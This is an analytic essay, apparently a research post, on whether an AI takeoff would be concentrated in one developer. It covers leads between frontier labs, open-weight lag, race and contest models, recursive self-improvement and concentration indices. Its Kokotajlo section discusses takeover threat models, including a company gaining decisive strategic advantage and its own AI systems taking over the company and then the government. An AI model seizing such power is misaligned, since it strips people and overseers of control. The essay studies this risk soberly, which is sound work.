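Counting models exaggerates how often one developer lost the lead to another, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. In a later set of scores from Epoch AI, the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. Leaving out GPT-4's, the median completed lead lasted about eleven weeks. OpenAI had the top model on roughly 80 percent of the days in that period (calculated). Anthropic and Google took the lead several times but usually lost it within weeks. OpenAI therefore seems to have led most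 of the time without getting far ahead.

Some of the nine changes may be noise. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, much less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds new benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one version of the index and 0.8 points ahead in a later one. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

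OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 regained it for Anthropic on 9 November, scoring 174 to Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI. The ECI record has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so Fable's five-point lead represented about four months of progress. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which equalled Fable 5.2's score, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

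A gap in points can be converted into months of progress, but this is a poor estimate of how long the lead will last, because rivals are already working on their next models when the leader publishes its score. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic's actual lead was probably much shorter than four months.

Which developer is ahead also depends on the measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 on another combined index. SemiAnalysis ranks it first on a new benchmark of economically valuable work, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. The earlier GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but was also weaker at software engineering, where *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,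 but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives it 164 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 167.

Software engineering ability probably matters more to a takeoff than mathematical ability, because developers could use it to speed up their own research. The threshold that would matter most, an AI system able to replace the researchers who build it, may still be some way off. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee. The threshold index is undefined for any threshold that no developer has passed.

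### When anyone can download the ability

The threshold index assumes that each developer controls its own model. Once an open-weight model passes a threshold, anyone with enough chips can run it, so n could quickly reach the hundreds and the index would fall close to zero. The delay before this happens, called the open-weight lag, is the longest closed developers can expect to keep a capability to themselves.

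Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough check on its overall estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The lag depends on which release is measured. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first closed model to exceed that score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released a month before Kimi K3, matched a level that closed models had first reached about seven months earlier (both lags calculated).

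Estimates of the lag for cyber tasks are similar or somewhat longer, at four to seven months. A recent experiment by Epoch AI makes such a lag plausible. In an offline test, GLM 5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, used published security fixes to successfully attack six versions of Firefox that had not yet received them, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome. Epoch AI published the results in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the two models' tests are too different for that interval to count as a lag.

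The overall lag indicates when the public can expect to have a model with a given general score. It is less useful for predicting when the public will have a particular dangerous ability, since models with equal average scores can differ widely on individual tasks. The cyber lag is better for that purpose, and defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. But most evidence on cyber ability comes from tests without active defences, so the lag is a poor guide to when open-weight models could break into well-defended systems.

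Open-weight developers also benefit from the leaders' work, through distillation and published methods, so a four-month lag doesn't mean that they could replace the leaders and keep progress going at the same speed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models, have been four to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, averaging seven.

The best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI, so an ability that only one company has today may soon run on a home computer. This suggests that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage without improving its models. This spread of abilities would matter a great deal in a takeoff that lasted a decade, but most of it would come too late in one that lasted a few months.

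### Leaders without a market share

Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public. It gave a limited group of defensive partners access through Project Glasswing, according to the security company Airbus Protect (2026). GPT-5.5 was generally available when AISI published its results, according to the programmer Willison (2026). If the market were defined as models able to finish the first simulation, OpenAI would soon have had nearly all the customers, although Anthropic was the first to have such a model.

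The ECI didn't show Anthropic's lead either. Epoch AI's list of models includes an early version of Mythos Preview but gives it no score. On 7 April, Anthropic's best scored model was Opus 4.6, 3.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or about three months at the recent rate of progress (calculated). The ECI therefore placed Anthropic about three months behind when it had the only model known to have passed AISI's test. The two measures cover different abilities, so Anthropic may not have been ahead in everything, but a general index can't be used to check this without a score for Anthropic's best model.

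A model can also keep improving after it has been announced. Between AISI's two reports, Mythos Preview went from three completions in ten runs to six, and from failing the second simulation to finishing it. AISI learned this because Anthropic gave it a newer checkpoint. AISI notes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases", which is a serious problem for any index that changes only when a developer releases something.

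OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 left a similar gap in the record. Anyone comparing public models that autumn had to compare Anthropic's and Google's with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had built a later model. No independent score for GPT-6.1 Astra has appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was further ahead than it looked. A shelved model can still help with research unless the developer also stops using it internally. Safety problems serious enough to prevent a release are a good reason to stop internal use, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer has.

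Sometimes a result reveals that a stronger model exists before the public can use it. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, a news digest by Linford (2026), reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days after the digest appeared. If the system used that model, the public was days or weeks behind Anthropic. It may instead have used a stronger model that Anthropic still hasn't released.

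Developers increasingly restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limits it to approved security customers. A public test of the safeguarded version of a model can underestimate what its developer can do.

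Some people regard a lead held by a few closed developers as protection. The restricted release of Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders a head start, but Axios described that head start as disappearing faster than expected once GPT-5.5 arrived. Zvi argues in *AI #197* that some future abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. On this view, a high threshold index is good news as long as the developers past the threshold behave responsibly. Anyone worried about a local takeoff would still find it troubling, because the protection depends on a few companies being able to do what everyone else can't.

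### What a lead of a few weeks is worth

The simplest interpretation of these short leads is that a takeoff would be distributed. Two companies passed the same threshold within weeks, and the lead on the ECI has rarely lasted more than a few months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees stronger cyberattack skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, any developer near the frontier should acquire them soon, and Anthropic did not need a secret method to be first.

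But a short lead could be enough if progress became very fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. If task length doubles every d months and a rival is L months behind, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the rival can. The values below come from this formula.

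| Rival's lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 1.08 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.8 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 2.8 times | 128 times |

At February's rate, the interval between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 corresponds to an 8 percent difference in task length. If the doubling time fell to a month, a four-month lag that now looks harmless would put the rival four doublings behind. Doublings measure a lead better than weeks do, though a task 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as valuable. Whether such a gap would let the leader shut out its rivals depends on how large the advantage of being first is.

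The table holds the lag constant as progress speeds up, but among released models, faster progress has so far come with leads that are both shorter in time and smaller in ECI points. The ECI record rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and by about 14 points a year afterward. At those rates, GPT-4's 352 days in the lead equaled almost 6 points, while a typical seven-week lead now equals about 2.

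That pattern would probably continue if rivals sped up for the same reasons as the leader, for example because they all had AI systems that could do research. It would be less likely to continue if rivals had to wait for something that AI can't easily accelerate, such as computing capacity, which Anthropic orders more than a year ahead. A rival that relied on learning from the leader's released models could also fall behind quickly if the leader stopped releasing them.

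## Models of a race in which being first pays disproportionately

Developers' leads over one another have so far lasted weeks or months, which could be enough to decide a race where the first to finish takes most of the reward. A concentration index calculated from compute or revenue would not show this, because a small difference in share could lead to a large difference in outcome. Economists and participants in the takeoff debate have both developed models in which small differences grow.

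### When a small lead makes rivals give up

A patent gives most of an invention's commercial value to the firm that invents it first. In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled several firms competing for one patent. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more gives it a higher hazard rate, meaning a higher chance of success in any given month. If firm i's hazard rate is hᵢ, its chance of winning is hᵢ/Σhⱼ. A firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so no firm ever gets ahead or has a reason to quit halfway.

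In later models, firms accumulate progress, so a lead matters a great deal. Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth $100 million. Firm A needs three more steps and firm B needs four. Each step costs $5 million and takes a month, and neither firm can work faster. Without a rival, B would spend $20 million and make $80 million in profit. With A ahead, B would finish a month too late, so it gives up at once. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1985 how a lead can settle a race in this way, leaving the leader to proceed almost as if it had no rival.

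The result changes when progress depends on chance. Suppose both firms pay $5 million a month and each month one of them, with equal probability, completes a step. B now wins 34 percent of the time, and the race lasts 4.8 months on average. B expects to win about $34 million and spend about $24 million, so it stays in the race.

Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole had drawn the same distinction in 1983. If firms can watch each other closely, an arbitrarily small head start can drive a rival out. The rival keeps competing if it can overtake the leader before the leader notices and responds, or if a single discovery can put it ahead. Harris and Vickers added in 1987 that when progress is uncertain, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close.

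Frontier AI looks more like the uncertain race, because developers can't see each other's unreleased models and the lead has changed hands often. The second developer can also profit. OpenAI was the second developer whose model completed AISI's simulated attack, and it could sell that model to everyone while Anthropic restricted access to its own. SpaceXAI comes closest to a discouraged follower, since its parent company, SpaceX, rents a whole data centre to Anthropic. But SpaceX kept building capacity faster than it rented it out, so it seems to be running a rental business rather than giving up the race.

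### From effort to the chance of winning

The economist Gordon Tullock published a more general formula in 1980, for lobbyists competing for a government favour. If contestant i makes an effort xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢ^r / Σ xⱼ^r.

The exponent r determines how strongly effort affects the result. If r is 0, all contestants have the same chance of winning, and if r is 1, their chances are proportional to their effort. As r rises further, the contestant who makes the most effort becomes almost certain to win. Loury's race is a special case in which each firm's hazard rate is proportional to its spending raised to the power r.

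The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's median estimates of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. The chances and index values are calculated from these estimates.

| Developer | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 36% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 17% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 5% | 1% |
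| HHI of the chances | 2,219 | 2,690 | 3,730 |

The HHI of winning chances is the probability that the same developer would win two separate contests. It rises from 22 percent to 37 percent between the first column and the last.

Nobody has measured r for AI, so its value is an assumption, and the choice matters more than any error in the HHI of compute. A higher r also magnifies errors in the compute estimates. If DeepMind's compute varies across its 90 percent interval while the other developers stay at their medians, its chance of winning ranges from 18 to 36 percent when r is 1 and from 8 to 77 percent when r is 4.

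Compute doesn't predict well which developer has led so far, so it is hard to estimate r from past winners. At the end of 2024, the median estimate of DeepMind's compute was higher than OpenAI's, so any positive r would make DeepMind the favourite. Yet OpenAI had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for most of the period from early 2024 to mid-2026. The estimate of DeepMind's compute may be wrong, or developers may differ in how much they get from each chip. In either case, a contest function based only on compute leaves out something important.

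The developers' willingness to keep spending gives a second clue. Suppose n equal developers compete for a single prize worth V, and each adds to its effort until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. Each then spends

x = r × V × (n − 1)/n²

for an expected prize of V/n. It breaks even only if r is at most n/(n − 1). With five developers, that limit is 1.25. If r were 2, only two could stay in without expecting to lose money, and above 2 even two equals would lose. The presence of five well-funded developers therefore suggests a low r. But the evidence is weak, because they also earn revenue along the way and their investors may be too optimistic.

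### When progress speeds up further progress

The contest formula treats effort as fixed. In the takeoff debate, the usual concern is that AI will help to build better AI, so a developer's progress depends on how far it has already come. The simplest version is

dA/dt = A^k,

where A is a developer's capability, or the efficiency of its algorithms, and k is the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three cases by the size of this exponent, which economists call an elasticity. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises and the acceleration fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth speeds up by itself.

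Let k be 1.5 and let two developers start at 1.1 and 1.0. The solution is

A(t) = (A₀^(−1/2) − t/2)^(−2),

where A₀ is the starting value. The values below come from that formula, with the unit of time left open.

| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's multiple of rival | Two-firm HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5,011 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 5,039 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 16 | 1.5 | 5,206 |
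| 1.8 | 350 | 100 | 3.5 | 6,540 |

With exponential growth (k = 1), both developers' capabilities would have grown about sixfold by time 1.8, so the leader would still be 1.1 times as capable as its rival and the index would still be 5,011. With k at 0.5, the leader's capability would have fallen to 1.05 times its rival's.

The index gives late warning because it rises by less than 200 points by time 1.5 and then by over 1,300 in the short time that remains.

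The lead measured in time, however, doesn't grow. The rival reaches 1.1 at time 0.093 and from then on repeats the leader's path, 0.093 behind. If one unit of time is a year, that is 34 days. With exponential growth the lag is almost the same, 35 days, so stronger feedback changes how much a five-week lead matters but doesn't lengthen it.

Under this equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1.91, so its growth must slow before then. If both developers hit a ceiling at 350, the rival reaches it 34 days after the leader and the gap disappears. The takeoff would then be local only if the leader had used those days to do something the rival could not undo.

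### A decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is sufficient for it "to achieve complete world domination". He argues that a faster takeoff makes this more likely. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project has probably finished before any other begins. If it lasts many years, several projects can go through it together, and none need become dominant.

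Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, challenged the second half of this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He assumed a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would have been a heavy favourite against the entire world of 1910. No nation ever got 30 years ahead, but if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent.

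Kokotajlo argued that one project can get far ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones, so it does not have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, as the usual objection assumes. Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a month, the leading project makes ten more that it keeps to itself, and its nearest rival makes and keeps nine. After two years the leader has access to 2,640 ideas and the rival to 2,616. The leader produced less than a tenth of all the ideas, but its lead grows by one idea a month.

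Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff and live on money from investors or governments, with the first company perhaps a year ahead of the second. Even if leaks cut that lead to six months, he thought it could equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, which implies progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At the speedup of 10 to 100 times that he began with, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the low end is far short of 30 years.

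*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, gives its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, 20 percent of the world's AI compute, which would contribute 400 points to a worldwide HHI. OpenAI had about 11 percent at the end of 2025. An antitrust agency would hardly notice a 20 percent share, but OpenBrain gets ahead with it by using AI to speed up its own research. In one of the two endings, the American government has the trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share to 50 percent and its contribution to 2,500 points.

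### Why the lead might not last

The most damaging reply came from Kokotajlo himself, who wrote in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the rival gains 109 ideas a month from its own work and the public's, so it would match the leader's 24 extra ideas in about a week. If everyone innovated ten times faster, it would match them in less than a day.

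He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. The equation with k at 1.5 behaves the same way. Public discoveries are like a wind behind both cars, and the more of their acceleration comes from the wind, the faster the lead shrinks when measured in time.

A project that produces only a small fraction of all progress would therefore struggle to keep even its initial lead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI had 28 percent of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. But compute is not the same as research, to which universities, chip designers and open-weight developers also contribute.

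Theft and leaks could close the gap too. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that these would not speed up along with research, since they depend on people and institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb, which supports his view of how long copying takes after a theft. But when feedback is strong, one good leak can narrow the gap a lot. In the example with k at 1.5, suppose that at time 1.7 the rival copies enough to reach 90 percent of the leader's level. At time 1.8 the rival is then at about 287 instead of 100, against the leader's 350, and the HHI is 5,049 instead of 6,540 (calculated).

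Employees can legally carry ideas between companies. Several of the leading American developers are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements. Kokotajlo argued that AI progress comes largely from rare, talented people talking face to face. If so, companies can more easily keep ideas from outsiders, but a few resignations can transfer more of a company's advantage to a competitor than they would in steelmaking.

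Rivals might also combine. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an embargo, because sharing research requires more than refusing to trade, and he added that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage. The contest formula gives an estimate of the incentive to combine. If the other four developers pooled their compute perfectly, OpenAI's chance of winning would stay at 28 percent with r at 1, but would fall from 36 to 14 percent with r at 2, and from 50 to 2 percent with r at 4 (calculated). A higher r favours a leader, but it favours a large coalition even more. Real companies would pool their work far less efficiently, and antitrust law might stop them from trying.

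Governments are the strongest potential rivals. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo had adopted, accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the government rather than fighting the United States. It would do this through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. This shifted the argument from research speed to politics, where neither side had much evidence.

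### Is the feedback strong enough?

Anthropic has published the most data on how much AI contributes to AI research. It rates its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborates, doing large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*), so their accuracy depends on how well those records describe the work.

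The share of research tasks an AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, people and AI would also have to do the remaining 74 percent about one and a half times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

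In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Newer evidence has superseded that judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI itself.

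Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's overall estimate that Anthropic's model development sped up to between 1.3 and 3 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and found that growth in compute did not explain it. It also warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant.

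Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's position has also changed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company declared, based on the models it expects to build, that it had met a safety-policy threshold concerning AI doubling the pace of progress. The safety document for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, from a day earlier, says that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

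A doubling of the pace is consistent with an exponent below 1, at 1 or above it. To distinguish these cases, one would have to know how much each further improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by following the loop around once:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so raising research effort by a given proportion eventually raises efficiency by about the same proportion.
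- Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points.
- To sustain itself, the loop must turn those 6.5 points into at least another 2.7-fold increase in research effort. This works out to 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each ECI point.

The economists estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The economists spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and assumed that AI had added nothing to productivity at the start. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain below 9 percent per point.

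In informal Slack polls in October 2026, some Anthropic employees estimated the speedup from the latest model at up to 12 times, according to Diario Popular. Spread over 16 points, that would be about 15.5 percent per point (calculated), just above the threshold. But the October model was presumably several points ahead of Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be smaller. People are also poor judges of their own speed.

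The calculation gives some reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself by mid-2026, but much less reason to expect that it won't do so later. The economists believe the gain per point has been rising, and two of them, in a METR note (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take the claim that there is no clear one largely on trust.

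Several bottlenecks are plausible. Research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas, and a developer can't increase its supply of chips as quickly as its supply of AI researchers. AI may also improve some parts of a system and leave others unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI improves the second process a hundredfold but not the first, A rises only to 0.99. Further improvement to the second process can't raise A above 1, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops growing.

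If compute is the bottleneck, each developer's progress stays limited by its chips, and compute shares describe the race fairly well. If it isn't, Cunningham and colleagues expect that companies with small differences in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities and power. Their model has only one developer, so this is a judgement about the effects of acceleration that their calculations don't test.

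Anthropic's speedup would favour a local takeoff only if Anthropic could keep the causes secret. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic made the redactions partly because the redacted material could give others a roadmap to go faster. Kokotajlo predicted this hoarding, although McCandlish presented it as a way to limit risk as well as protect commercial secrets. The redactions also imply that Anthropic thinks its rivals don't yet know everything it knows.

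OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

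## Measures that track the leader instead of the whole industry

Whether a takeoff is local depends on how far one developer gets ahead of the others. The HHI sums the squared market shares of every firm in an industry, so it can rank industries misleadingly. Suppose industry A has one firm with 52 percent of sales and four firms with 12 percent each, while industry B has three equal firms. The HHI is 52² + 4 × 12² = 3,280 for A and 3,333 for B. This makes B slightly more concentrated, even though A's largest firm outsells all its competitors combined and no firm in B does.

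This happens because the HHI depends on both the number of firms and how unequal their shares are. Its numbers equivalent is n/(1 + V²), where n is the number of firms and V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the shares divided by the average share. In A, V is 0.8, so the numbers equivalent of the five firms is 5/1.64, or 3.05. In B, V is 0, so the numbers equivalent is 3. The large firm in A offsets most of the effect of the two extra firms, so A's HHI is only slightly lower than B's.

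### Raising the exponent

One solution is to change the power to which the shares are raised. In 1977 the economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed a whole family of indices:

N(α) = (Σ sᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The Hannah-Kay index, N, is always a number of equal-sized firms. At α = 2, N is one divided by the HHI. As α increases, the largest share counts for more, and N approaches one divided by the leader's share. Some references, including Open Risk Manual's *Hannah Kay Index*, define the index as the reciprocal of N, which equals the HHI at α = 2 and approaches the leader's share as α increases.

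At α = 3, industry A gives 0.52³ + 4 × 0.12³ = 0.1475, and raising that to the power −1/2 gives 2.6 equal firms. Industry B counts as 3 equal firms at any α, so A is now more concentrated. The table adds Epoch AI's median estimates of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025. All the values are calculated.

| α | Industry A | Industry B | Five developers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
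| 0 (counts firms) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 (HHI) | 3.05 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Very large (leader's share) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The order of A and B reverses at an α of about 2.08, so the HHI would not give the misleading ranking if its exponent were slightly higher than 2. *The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) reports that Hirschman and Herfindahl both knew other exponents would meet their requirements, and chose 2 because it was easy to calculate and related to standard measures of dispersion.

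The choice of exponent can decide a study's conclusion. Ahern and colleagues measured the concentration of employment in American industries with two exponents. At α = 2, the average industry had the equivalent of about 47 equal-sized firms in 1990 and about 30 by 2020, which supports the common view that concentration has risen. At α = 1, the equivalent number rose from 650 to 693, a slight fall in concentration. Both results come from the same firms, and large employers' share of employment in the average industry rose over the period.

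Choosing α therefore means deciding how much small firms matter. A point of market share gained by one firm adds 2^(α−1) times as much to the sum as a point gained by a firm half its size. That is twice as much at α = 2, four times at 3 and eight times at 4. Ahern and colleagues prefer α = 1, partly because the HHI works poorly in samples with a few enormous firms and thousands of small ones. Someone worried about a local takeoff has a reason to prefer a higher α, because the leader's position depends little on whether it has four distant followers or forty.

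A high exponent has two drawbacks. It gives almost no weight to a developer like DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. It also magnifies errors in the estimate of the largest share. If DeepMind's compute is at the top of its 90 percent interval instead of at the median, the equivalent number of equal firms for the five developers falls from 4.5 to 4.1 at α = 2, but from 3.5 to 2.8 if only the leader's share counts. Evidence can't determine the right value of α, because α reflects what the person measuring cares about. The contest exponent r describes how a race works, so evidence could in principle determine it.

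### The gap between first and second

The simplest measure of a leader is its share, which is 52 percent in industry A and 33 percent in industry B. This puts the two industries in the right order. But a leader with 52 percent could also be barely ahead of a single rival with 48 percent. Dividing the leader's share by the next largest share distinguishes the two cases, giving 4.3 in industry A and 1.08 in the industry split 52 to 48.

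The ratio of OpenAI's compute to DeepMind's at the end of 2025 is only 1.10, and Epoch AI's intervals for the two overlap. OpenAI has about half of DeepMind's compute if it is at the bottom of its interval and DeepMind is at the top, and more than twice as much in the opposite case. Both extremes are unlikely, but the uncertainty is much larger than OpenAI's estimated lead.

Errors in the estimates also tend to inflate the ratio of first to second, because whichever developer has the highest estimate counts as the leader and the ratio can't be less than 1. If OpenAI and DeepMind had the same amount of compute, and the errors in the two estimates were independent and roughly lognormal with the spread that Epoch AI's intervals imply, the estimates would differ by 10 percent or more about three-quarters of the time and by 25 percent or more about half the time (calculated). A measured ratio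 of 1.1 is therefore no evidence of a real lead.

Several economists have made indices from the gaps between firms' shares. The best known is John Kwoka's, which adds up the squared differences between each firm's share and the next largest. On the HHI's scale, industry A scores (52 − 12)² = 1,600, since its four small firms are equal, and industry B scores 0. The five developers score about 97. Only 7 of those points come from the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind. The rest come from gaps further down, mainly between DeepMind and Anthropic and between Meta and SpaceXAI, so even this index can rise without the leader getting further ahead.

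Mexico's competition authority has used another version, devised by Pascual García Alba. It divides each firm's squared share by the HHI, then squares and adds the results, so it is an HHI of the firms' contributions to the HHI. Industry A scores about 6,870 and industry B 3,333. The five developers score about 2,690, the same as the HHI of their chances of winning a contest with r at 2, because the two calculations are identical.

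A third approach drops the scale and gives a verdict. Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka (2008), in *Assessing market dominance*, proposed a test of whether a particular firm is dominant, with a bar that rises when its rivals are stronger or when new firms can enter more easily. The largest firm is dominant if its share s₁ exceeds

½ × [1 − γ(s₁² − s₂²)],

where s₂ is the share of the second-largest firm and γ is higher in markets that are harder to enter. If γ is 0, a firm needs a majority to be dominant. With γ at 1, the bar in industry A is 37 percent, which the leader easily clears. In industry B it is 50 percent, which nobody does. For the five developers it is 49 percent, and OpenAI had 28. If the other four had stayed at their median estimates, OpenAI would have needed about 43 percent of the total to count as dominant, which means nearly twice the compute it had (calculated).

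Entry into frontier AI is expensive, so a γ above 1 may be justified, but the formula provides no way to measure it. The Hannah–Kay family has the same weakness, since its results also depend on a number the user has to supply.

### A strong second firm can mean opposite things

*The Effect of Market Shares and Share Distribution on Industry Performance* (Kwoka, 1977) also tests which firms' market shares matter, by comparing margins of price over direct costs across 314 American manufacturing industries in 1972. The average margin was about 23 percent where the largest firm had less than 26 percent of the market, and 29 percent where it had more. A second-largest firm with at least 15 percent was also associated with higher margins. A third-largest firm with at least 16 percent was associated with margins 13 to 15 percentage points lower, but only five industries, including zinc and small-arms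 ammunition, had one that large. The shares of the fourth-largest and smaller firms made no measurable difference.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had 28, 26 and 19 percent of the five developers' compute, so all three exceed Kwoka's breakpoints. His results would suggest rivalry among them, because the third developer is strong. But these are shares of an input, and five industries are a weak basis for a rule.

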